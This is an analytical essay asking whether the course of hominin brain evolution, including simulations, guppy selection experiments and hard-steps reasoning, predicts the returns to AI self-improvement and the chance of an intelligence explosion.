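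Sexual selection can make the rewards even more lopsided. Suppose the best of ten suitors fathers half of the young and the other nine share the rest equally. A male who moves from second place to first, even by a tiny margin, then has nine times as many offspring. Female preference can also reinforce itself. Females who choose males that seem clever tend to have sons with the favoured trait and daughters with the same preference, so the genes for the trait and the preference spread together. Biologists call this Fisherian runaway, after the geneticist Ronald Fisher.

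These rewards are fitness returns. As Yudkowsky accepts, they would not carry over to an AI working on a scientific problem, because the solution doesn't depend on rivals. If an arms race drove hominin evolution, the spread of mutations for better thinking is weaker evidence that each one improved thinking substantially.

The improvements could still have been large. Gavrilets and Vose point out that a complex brain, once it exists, can serve many other purposes, including technology and language. An arms race explains why selection might have kept favoring small gains, but we have to judge the total gain by what people can do.

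### How much the models agree

| Model | Feedback | Needed to start | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Knowledge pays for larger brains, which hold more knowledge | Accurate copying and something worth copying | Risk of death rises with the square of brain size |
| Tricks and hunting skills | More skills make memory more valuable, and more memory preserves more skills | A useful skill that fits into a small memory | Children become costlier to raise, and lives are too short to fill a larger memory |
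| Contests for mates | More strategies reward learning, which spreads more strategies | Learning ability and capacity at the same time | Lower survival, and a built-in ceiling on capacity |

All three models combine feedback, a threshold and a limit set partly by the fitness penalty of large brains. Their agreement makes the general pattern more credible than any one simulation would. But the pattern is partly built in, because every modeller assumed that large brains carry this penalty and are useless without something to learn.

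The models differ on how rivalry within groups affects a take-off. Strong competition between individuals prevents a take-off in the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues but starts one in the other two models. A likely reason is that individuals in the Muthukrishna simulations can use a larger brain to learn more alone. In the other two models, invention happens at a fixed, low rate and a larger brain helps only with learning from others, so competition cannot favour learning alone. Individual rivalry also matters little in González-Forero's model, where the mix of challenges that best matches *Homo sapiens* includes none.

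Competition between groups matters mainly when skills benefit everyone. In the simulations by Markov and Markov, hunting skills alone produce no runaway unless groups compete, because without competition the whole population already gets all the available food. Tricks alone work best when groups don't compete. A culture with both skills and tricks produces large brains at every level of group competition tested, so a runaway depends less on one particular kind of society.

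None of the models explains why brain evolution went so far in only one lineage. Gavrilets and Vose explicitly leave that question open and warn against applying their results directly to human history. A threshold could explain this, but so could a rare combination of diet, social life and ancestry that would have enlarged brains without a runaway.

### Tests in primates, whales and octopuses

Muthukrishna and colleagues treated each outcome of their simulation as a species and compared the correlations across these species with published figures for living primates. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

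| Relationship | Simulated social learners | Simulated solitary learners | Living primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48–0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69, or 0.36 allowing for shared ancestry |
| Brain size and juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and juvenile period | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

For social learners, the model's correlations have the same signs as those in primates, but the two involving the juvenile period are far too weak. These two correlations appear only when the comparison includes species that learn almost entirely from others. They are close to zero among simulated species with a moderate reliance on social learning, which the modellers compare to capuchins and chimpanzees. The modellers reply that their second round of learning corresponds more closely to human adolescence than to the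 whole juvenile period. Biologists already knew the primate correlations, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Other explanations fit some of the same data. According to *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, primates with a relatively larger neocortex deceive one another more often, as one would expect if brains evolved for social competition. The paper argues, however, that this idea doesn't explain why animals would stay in close-knit groups whose members exploit them.

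Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz tested the cultural model on whales and dolphins in 2017. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, report that these animals' brain size, social structure and cultural behaviour were consistent with the model, though the data were poorer than for primates. Species with medium-sized groups had larger brains than those that form enormous pods. Group size alone is therefore a poor measure of how much an animal can learn from others.

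Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish offer a different kind of test, because many have large brains for invertebrates but live mostly alone, die young and sometimes eat one another. In the cultural model, large brains can also evolve through solitary learning if the environment is rich enough to support them. Basava and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and collected data on 79 species. After allowing for body size and ancestry, they found that brains were 0.58 standard deviations larger (95 percent interval 0.08 to 1.07) in species that live on or near the seafloor, where food is generally richer and more varied than in open water. Species that live in groups had slightly smaller brains, but the interval included zero.

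The cephalopod study is good evidence that a large brain doesn't require a rich social life. It is weaker support for the model, because the model allowed the relationship between brain size and sociality to be weak, absent or negative, and because other ecological theories also predict larger brains in richer habitats. In the original simulations, solitary species with larger brains still tended to live in larger groups, but the cephalopods show no sign of this pattern. The study also can't test the runaway, because it covers animals that supposedly never had one.

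### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Experiments can at least test what the models assume about costs and benefits. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, bred some lines of guppies for large brains relative to body size and others for small ones. Weighing a brain meant killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and chose which offspring to keep. After two generations the large-brained lines had brains 9 percent larger than the small-brained lines. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4 percent, and the large-brained lines had 11.9 percent more neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*.

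Larger brains brought some benefits. Large-brained females did better in a learning task, though Healy and Rowe questioned whether the result showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the claim that they learned better in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. But brain size did not predict which strategies females used when experimenters repeatedly reversed which choice earned a reward.

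The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, though each newborn was as large as usual, according to *BEING SMART COMES AT A PRICE*, a short journal report on the experiment. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. These results support the models' assumption that a larger brain can improve learning but reduce reproduction. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who helped develop the idea that brains compete with guts for energy, told National Geographic that other species may make different trade-offs and that she would like to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

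The guppies can't show whether brain growth reinforces itself. The experimenters chose which fish would breed, so a large brain brought the same reward whatever the other fish were like. In nature, sexual selection for showier males might still have enlarged brains as a by-product, since *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that brain size and male sexual traits are genetically linked.

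The speed of the guppies' response to selection supports Yudkowsky's view that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, and that producing larger brains was not the slow part of hominin evolution. If each set of lines accounted for half of the 15.4 percent difference in brain size, large-brained guppies gained about 1.4 percent per generation. At that rate a brain would triple in size in fewer than 80 generations, though the genetic variation would probably run out first. Hominin brains took around 80,000 generations to triple.

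## Can evolution's path predict an engineer's?

The guppy breeders enlarged brains about a thousand times as fast per generation as hominin evolution did, because they selected fish only for brain size. Engineers can also plan ahead, test parts separately and borrow from other designs. So even if we knew how the returns to better brains changed over hominin history, people or AI systems building minds might face quite different returns.

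### Foresight and blind search

Yudkowsky argues that engineers with foresight should find anything natural selection can achieve at least as easy as selection did. A step that is hard for evolution can still be easy for engineers. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times, for example in ATP synthase, a molecule that makes fuel for cells. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it, but selection needs a series of small improvements to follow, and half a wheel is rarely useful to an animal.

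Evolution started hundreds of millions of years before engineers did, but it works slowly because most useful mutations die out and the rest take many generations to spread.

The upper limit is plausible but not guaranteed. Engineers have not yet built a machine that can fully copy itself, which living cells have done for billions of years. Evolution also had a ready-made test environment in the real world, where it could try designs on something like 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that we need separate evidence that engineers are good at finding new methods. Anyone confident enough about that hardly needs the argument from evolution, because engineers that good could also solve problems that evolution could not.

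Yudkowsky then applies the limit to the pace of AI. He would be astonished if engineers who had taken 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* needed another 90 to reach the human level, because evolution took far longer to produce *H. erectus* than to get from there to us. The table compares this case with one in which engineers are faster than evolution by the same factor throughout.

| Stretch | Evolution | Engineers, same factor throughout | Engineers, 80 and 90 years |
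|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons to *H. erectus* | 498 million years | 80 years | 80 years (6 million times as fast) |
| *H. erectus* to people today | 2 million years | 4 months | 90 years (22,000 times as fast) |

Engineers are far faster than evolution in both cases, so both cases fit the upper limit on difficulty. But that limit doesn't determine how difficulty changes from one step to the next, and a takeoff depends on that change. Yudkowsky admits this gap in the argument.

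He replies that the second case is possible but improbable, because we have no evidence that the engineers' advantage would shrink so much at just that point. Humans and chimpanzees also share most of their brain structures, so anyone who could build *H. erectus* would already have a working cortex and cerebellum. He compares human intelligence to icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have, and thinks it would be odd if engineers could build the shared structures but struggled with the rest.

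If someone from the future told him that the second stretch had taken as long as the first, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *H. erectus* without building anything like its brain. Chess programs had already beaten people in this way, using methods that were of little use for anything else. AI's development since then has made this exception important.

### Where AI stands on the animal ladder

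Yudkowsky measures AI on a scale that runs from a rock through a bacterium, a spider, a lizard, a mouse and a chimpanzee to a human. In 2013 he thought AI was moving up it slowly but steadily. Christiano has suggested a similar scale based on computing power, in which each tenfold increase is roughly one step along a series of insects, small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans.

The AI models of 2026 don't match any one stage in the evolution of intelligence. They can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but they are much weaker at some other tasks, such as judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. Evolution produced language and mathematics very late, whereas language models have worked with language from the start. Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris have proposed calling an AI "dog-level" if it would do about as well as a dog when put in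 place of a dog's brain. A model could fail that test and still be better at mathematics than almost any person.

Developers may be making AI more uneven. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that the AI industry once aimed at general intelligence but now concentrates on coding and AI research.

This weakens the comparison with cake and icing. AI has acquired some of the icing without much of the cake, so evolution's quick passage from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans doesn't show that AI will soon acquire the abilities it still lacks. Evolution may have refined some of those abilities over hundreds of millions of years. They could still be easy for engineers, but we can't tell from the ladder.

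Uneven ability doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI with the general intelligence of *H. erectus* but exceptional programming ability might be able to improve itself to the human level. The feedback loop depends on how good an AI is at AI research, which we can't infer from an animal's place on the ladder of intelligence.

### How much computing did evolution use?

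Another yardstick is the computing needed to repeat evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom start with about 10^19 living insects and generously give each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. Adding other animals brings the total to about 10^25 neurons. A simple simulation of one neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore need

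10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom put the range at 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the model of a neuron is, although their own inputs suggest a lower end of about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time was capable of 10^16. Ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so a century of progress at that rate would only just have reached 10^31.

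Evolution wasted much of this effort. It kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and much of its selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems. In dangerous environments, selection for intelligence was weak because animals died before the benefits of learning could outweigh its drawbacks. Engineers could avoid such waste, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

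The estimate is therefore a very loose upper bound. No AI developer has used even a ten-billionth of the lowest estimate to train a model, yet AI already surpasses most people at many intellectual tasks. This comparison somewhat overstates engineers' efficiency, because models learn from human writing and so start with much of what evolution and culture produced. We also can't infer from evolution's total whether returns diminish, because the total would be the same whether the early steps or the late ones used most of it.

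It also assumes that simulating one planet would be enough. If evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, an engineer who copied its methods might have to simulate a vast number of planets.

### Why every civilisation finds that it evolved

Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Every civilisation would still find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, because nobody exists on the others to observe that it hadn't. This observer selection effect means we can't infer from our existence alone that intelligence is easy to evolve.

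Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare the two main rules. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, putting each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, in this case everyone God created. All of them are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent are if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number then cancels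 this advantage, leaving the two equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. It would still favour that view if all other evidence favoured the opposite by a trillion trillion to one. It also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are. Some people reject the assumption because it draws such strong conclusions from so little evidence.

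Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence is no evidence either way if the group consists of evolved intelligent beings, so we have to look at the details of Earth's history. The last common ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. Observer selection guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that other lineages did, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was not extremely hard.

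This evidence is limited because the shared ancestor may already have had a feature that evolved only by great luck, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that could never lead to human-level thought. No other living species has reached that level, though the first to reach it might have prevented others from doing so. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence gives mixed or perhaps moderate support to the view that evolving intelligence was not extremely hard.

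### Locks, luck and the last six million years

The timing of events provides more evidence. A hard step is one that our existence required but that takes longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, compares a series of such steps to locks that someone must open by trial and error before time runs out.

Suppose many people each have an hour to open two locks in turn, and we hear only from those who succeed. The first lock takes 10 hours on average and the second takes 100. About one person in 2,000 opens both. Each lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of trying, so spending 10 minutes on the first and 40 on the second is as likely as the reverse. On average, the winners spend about 20 minutes on each lock and have 20 minutes left. If the second lock took a million hours on average, only one person in 20 million would succeed,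 but the winners' times would look the same.

Hard steps should therefore be spread roughly evenly through the history of any planet with observers, however hard each one is. The time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable should be similar to the gaps between steps. We can estimate from the timing of the steps how many there were, but not how hard they were.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, state that the chance of completing n hard steps by a given time rises as the nth power of that time. If Earth has about a fifth of its habitable period left, then among planets that complete all n steps while habitable, the share that finish at least this early is 0.8^n. That is 21 percent for 7 steps, about 1 percent for 20 and about two in ten billion for 100. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck could explain a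 few steps in our history but not hundreds, so it can't have sped up the evolution of intelligence throughout.

With seven hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the average wait is almost 700 million years. The chance that a particular wait lasted six million years or less, roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, is under 1 percent. Yudkowsky therefore considers the time from *Australopithecus* to *H. sapiens* too short to be a plausible hard step, and thinks even the fifty million years from mouse-like ancestors to humans is probably too short.

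Shulman and Bostrom draw a weaker conclusion, that at most one hard step has occurred since the split. This is safer because the last six million years could include the end of a much longer wait. Suppose many animals had been capable of evolving symbolic language for 300 million years, but none did until hominins got lucky. That wait would be an ordinary length for a hard step, and if everything after language was easy, we should expect to find ourselves living soon after it appeared. But six million years is too short for two hard steps in a row, or for a very hard step that only hominins could begin.

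Some researchers think intelligence was one of evolution's hard steps. The physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced the hard-steps model in 1983, suggested two such steps, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) includes intelligence among the major transitions and finds that such transitions probably take longer, on average, than Earth's lifetime. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) singles out the genetic code and symbolic language. Each needed a code, a way to interpret it and feedback to keep the two matched, and none of these is much use without the others. Language might be hard to evolve for this reason, but Prokopenko and colleagues present the explanation as a conjecture.

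Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps. Animals, for example, may have evolved readily once there was enough oxygen. A step can also look unique because the first species to take it kept later ones from taking it, or because other lineages that took it died out, as other hominins with human-like intelligence may have.

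In a reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any single step may have waited for the right conditions. But he argues that without hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between the major steps to be about as long as the billion years or so that life on Earth has left. This is a good argument that some steps were hard, but it doesn't show that language or human intelligence was one of them.

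The dispute affects how we read the hominin record. If a lucky step made human intelligence possible, we can infer little from its date about how long such a step usually takes. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes the same point about the early origin of life, whose timing may be a selection effect and "not a rate measurement". But one lucky step can't account for two million years of brain growth, which required many genetic changes, so luck is a poor explanation for why that growth never slowed sharply.

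A step that was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, as wheels were. If the lucky step was language, AI developers didn't have to repeat it, because they could train their models on human text.

### Two ways of searching

We know from the human brain that human-level intelligence can run on about 20 watts and can be reached through a series of changes small enough for evolution to find. Those facts are useful to engineers, but the rate at which evolution made the changes is much less so, because it depended on features of natural selection that AI research doesn't share.

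| Feature | Natural selection | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | More surviving offspring | Better scores and more useful products |
| What one round passes on | Genes, and little of what each animal learned | Code, data, research results and sometimes the trained model |
| Costs that limit size | Food, childbirth and a long childhood | Money, chips and electricity |
| Length of a round | About 25 years in humans | Seconds for some software changes, months for a large training run |
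| Spread of gains to rivals | Almost none between species | Often fast, through publications, staff and products |

Some of these differences change how hard a step is, as well as how fast it happens. Selection has no foresight, so a larger brain has to lead to more offspring almost at once, whereas a company can lose money on a large model for years because it expects the next one to be profitable. Engineers can therefore cross some gaps that stop evolution, although they may run out of money or chips where evolution faced no comparable limit.

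We also can't convert evolution's rate into a rate for research by adjusting for the length of a round. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage can take 22,000 years to spread, and a developer could complete 88,000 consecutive three-month training runs in that time. But a training run and the spread of a mutation don't produce the same amount of improvement, and many mutations can spread at once, so we can't infer from this ratio how much faster AI should improve.

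### Can rivals copy the gains?

Humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees partly because chimpanzees could not acquire hominin genes. Ideas, however, spread easily between rivals, so we shouldn't assume that one AI developer would leave the others behind in the same way. Yudkowsky gives the example of China's economy, which was growing at about 8 percent a year while Australia's grew at 3 percent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced.

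Suppose a leading developer's AI improves by 10 percent a month and a rival's by 8 percent. If they share nothing, the leader's AI is three times as capable as its rival's after five years and nine times after ten. If the rival can instead copy whatever the leader had six months ago, the leader's AI is never more than about 1.8 times as capable. But copying only limits the lead in months, and the same lead means a larger gap in capability when AI improves faster. If the leader's AI doubled in capability every week, a six-month lead would make it 67 million times as capable as its rival's.

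For this reason Yudkowsky leans towards expecting a single project to pull far ahead. He thinks returns on reinvestment will be large enough to turn even a lead of a few days into a decisive one. Secrecy would help the leader, as would AI designs too different for one project to use another's improvements. He takes the possibility that no project pulls far ahead more seriously than he once did, partly because open-source chess programs improved faster when their developers could share algorithms.

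Even if AI systems shared their gains widely, people might be left out. An AI could copy a better way of thinking from another AI, but nobody could install it in a human brain, so we would be in much the same position as chimpanzees.

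## Does intelligence get harder to improve?

Engineers' own research record is better evidence about the returns they face than evolution's timeline is. In many fields, people have had to put in more and more effort to sustain the same pace of progress. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion expect self-improving AI to face the same problem.

### The sceptics' case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion rely on assumptions about growth that they have not supported. He disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That would require growth to stay fast over an enormous range of ability, and Thorstad thinks such a claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

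He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. People find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. Physical resources run short, and one slow part can hold back a whole process. If AI does nine-tenths of research instantly but the last tenth takes as long as ever, research becomes ten times as fast and can't get any faster.

Thorstad also stresses that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in some abilities. An online *Summary* of the paper lists chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the prediction of oil reserves as examples. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 33-millionfold over fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

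This argument is weaker than it looks, because a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another, as with chess ratings and the odds of winning. Thorstad's supporters can fairly ask for a better measure that improves exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, because it has doubled about every seven months. But spending on AI has also grown exponentially, so this trend doesn't show that returns are constant or increasing.

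Chalmers had argued from observation for the opposite view. Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet his designs led to the computer, while most people design nothing of comparable importance. Small differences in ability therefore seem to produce large differences in what people create. Thorstad replies that this evidence concerns a narrow range of ability around the human level. Returns could be high there and fall later, but an intelligence explosion needs them to stay high.

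The best-known data on how much research new ideas take come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided the growth rate of an output by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors per chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the beginning. Crop yields and the wider US economy show a similar decline in growth per researcher. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*, in the magazine Works in Progress, adds that regulators approve fewer blockbuster drugs and that breakthrough patents are well below their peak, though some researchers dispute that science is slowing.

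François Chollet, an AI researcher, applied the same idea to self-improvement in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries produce better instruments, software and methods for further discoveries. The people and money devoted to it have also grown exponentially. Yet he thinks its progress is roughly linear, because each field gets harder, large groups are difficult to coordinate, and newcomers must learn more before they can contribute. Chollet had already questioned the speed of progress in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), and later added a note that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied data for the hypothesis.

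He also argues that most problem-solving ability does not come from the brain alone. People rely on language, tools and institutions, and those with exceptionally high IQs seldom achieve exceptional things. Billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed a mind better than itself. A better AI would therefore still depend on a civilisation that improves slowly.

Science has feedback loops, as Chollet says, but they have never included better researchers. Physicists in 2000 had computers that physicists in 1900 lacked, but their brains were much the same. Scientists also couldn't copy themselves, whereas an AI company can run a million more copies of a good AI researcher if it has enough computers. Past science shows how hard new ideas become to find, but it is a poor guide to what happens when discoveries produce more and better researchers.

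Robin Hanson has a different reason for doubting an explosion within a single project. He thinks ability consists mostly of a huge number of separate skills, facts and tools, and that people improve it through many small advances, which spread when others copy them, buy them or learn of them through leaks. One project would then struggle to outgrow the rest of the world. If it does 1 percent of the world's research, it must become 99 times as productive to match everyone else combined.

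A public contest gives Hanson's description some support. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. They have cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, as The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric*. That 33-fold gain took 82 recorded steps, so the average step made training only about 4 percent faster. No step was a great breakthrough, but everyone could build on the last one, and the small gains compounded quickly. Hanson's view is a good reason to expect gradual progress spread over many groups, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress.

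AI companies also share less than the volunteers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, explaining that some of it could speed up other developers. So the company believes that rivals could use its discoveries, as Hanson would expect, and is trying to prevent this.

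Hanson asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent and had noticed no acceleration. At that pace, reaching human-level ability from scratch would take two to four centuries. AI has since improved far faster than those answers implied, which is a reason not to judge future returns by how slow early progress felt.

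### Costlier steps can still come faster

In the standard research model, once AI does the research, self-improvement slows down only if the returns ratio (doublings of efficiency per doubling of research input) is below 1. Each improvement can therefore take more research than the last without self-improvement slowing down, contrary to what sceptics commonly infer.

The ratio is well above 1 in Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips, which sceptics often cite. Over 43 years, research rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings in transistor count for each doubling of research.

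| Field | Growth in research effort | Growth in output | Doublings of output per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | 4.2 doublings | about 21 doublings | about 5 |
| Productivity of the US economy since the 1930s | 4.5 doublings | about 1.5 doublings | about 0.3 |

Ideas got harder to find in both chips and the US economy as a whole, and growth per researcher fell by more than 5 percent a year in each. But growth would have sped up if the number of researchers had risen in proportion to transistor counts, and slowed down if it had risen in proportion to US productivity. The sceptics' argument therefore also depends on AI software resembling the whole economy more than it resembles chips.

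The chip figure doesn't establish an explosion in hardware either. New chips needed new factories and machines, whose costs also rose, and the extra transistors did not design the next chips. But if software and chips both add to the AI workforce, and research on each grows in step with that workforce, the simplest version of the model adds their ratios. A software ratio of 0.8 would then not prevent acceleration, provided factories could keep up.

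Discoveries have enlarged the research workforce before. Ord recounts a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the past million years, the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. More people had more ideas, which led to better techniques that could feed more people. This feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but they suggest that the feedback outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas for a very long time.

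### Estimates for AI software

Measuring the ratio for AI requires defining what makes software better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures this by the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given capability level. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computing, software efficiency has doubled.

Researchers can estimate the ratio without measuring separately how much extra labour helps and how quickly ideas get harder. In the research model, the percentage growth of efficiency is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). Suppose research input L and efficiency A both grow at steady rates. The benefit of extra input must then exactly offset the extra difficulty, so

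λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

If efficiency doubles every nine months while research input doubles every twelve, the ratio of their growth rates is 12/9, or about 1.3. This ratio is a poor estimate of the returns to research if spending has recently surged, because efficiency takes time to respond.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made a first attempt at such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of statistical methods with several case studies. They fitted the research model to records of software performance and the effort behind it. For computer vision, they used the decline in computing needed to recognise images at a given accuracy, and obtained a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio was about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose development is easier to track. The two results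 fall on opposite sides of 1, and neither is for the kind of large language model that might automate AI research.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared efficiency gains in image recognition and language models with the growth of research effort, and concluded that the feedback loop could well overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median ratio of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and let the ratio fall as software approached its physical limits. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten. These figures are judgements about uncertain inputs, not a statistical confidence range.

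Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) mainly work out what follows from such ratios when several sectors feed into one another. Their result shows which numbers matter, but it doesn't make the software estimate more certain.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the efficiency data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares two estimates. Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to pretrain a model to a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The newer analysis covers 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after pretraining, and finds a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year. Both figures are rates of progress, so calculating returns from them also requires a figure for research input, of which the table uses two.

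| Efficiency gain per year | Ratio if research input doubles each year | Ratio if it quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 16-fold | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 5.9 | 3.0 |

The rows with higher efficiency figures probably exaggerate progress at the frontier. They measure how efficiently later developers can reach a level others have already reached, and these developers can learn from published methods or train on the leader's outputs. But even with the lowest efficiency figure, the choice between two plausible growth rates for research input determines whether the ratio is above or below 1.

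Input is also hard to measure because companies not only employ more researchers but also buy more computers for experiments and now use AI to do some of the work. Counting only people understates the growth of input and so inflates the ratio. Counting all spending on computers may do the reverse, because companies use many of those computers to serve customers.

The benefit of some improvements also depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example using mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. The method might improve efficiency by 10 percent in a training run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in one of 10^25. Anyone who measured its benefit only in the large run would credit research with a gain that came partly from more computing power. During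 an explosion driven by software alone, computing power stays roughly constant, so that part of the gain would disappear.

Davidson accepts that this counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months. In the same example, if the method's benefit rises evenly with each tenfold increase in scale, and training runs quadruple in size every year, the benefit grows by only about 4 percent in three months. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, these methods are weak evidence against projecting past software progress into the future, and they can support either side of the debate, depending on the rest of one's model. Davidson asks companies to publish data that would let outsiders check.

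### Can cleverness replace experiments?

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If AI supplied a thousand times as many researchers but no more computers, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results. This is probably the most serious objection to the idea that software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion, and it could hold even if the measured returns ratio is above 1.

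The ratio comes from a period in which labour and computing grew together. Suppose it was 1.4, so that doubling both inputs produced 1.4 doublings of efficiency, and each input was responsible for half the effect. Doubling labour alone would then produce only 0.7 doublings, and progress would slow. Labour would have to account for at least 71 percent of the effect to keep the ratio at 1 by itself.

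Those shares can change. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. When σ is high, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The table assumes that labour and computing power start out equally important and that computing power stays fixed.

| σ | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
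|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Growth might still accelerate at first, but the feedback must weaken as output nears that ceiling. The rows for σ from 0.5 to 2.6 differ by less than a factor of three with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 150 with a thousand times the labour. A company that has only begun to automate research would therefore learn little about how strongly a lack of computers will limit it later.

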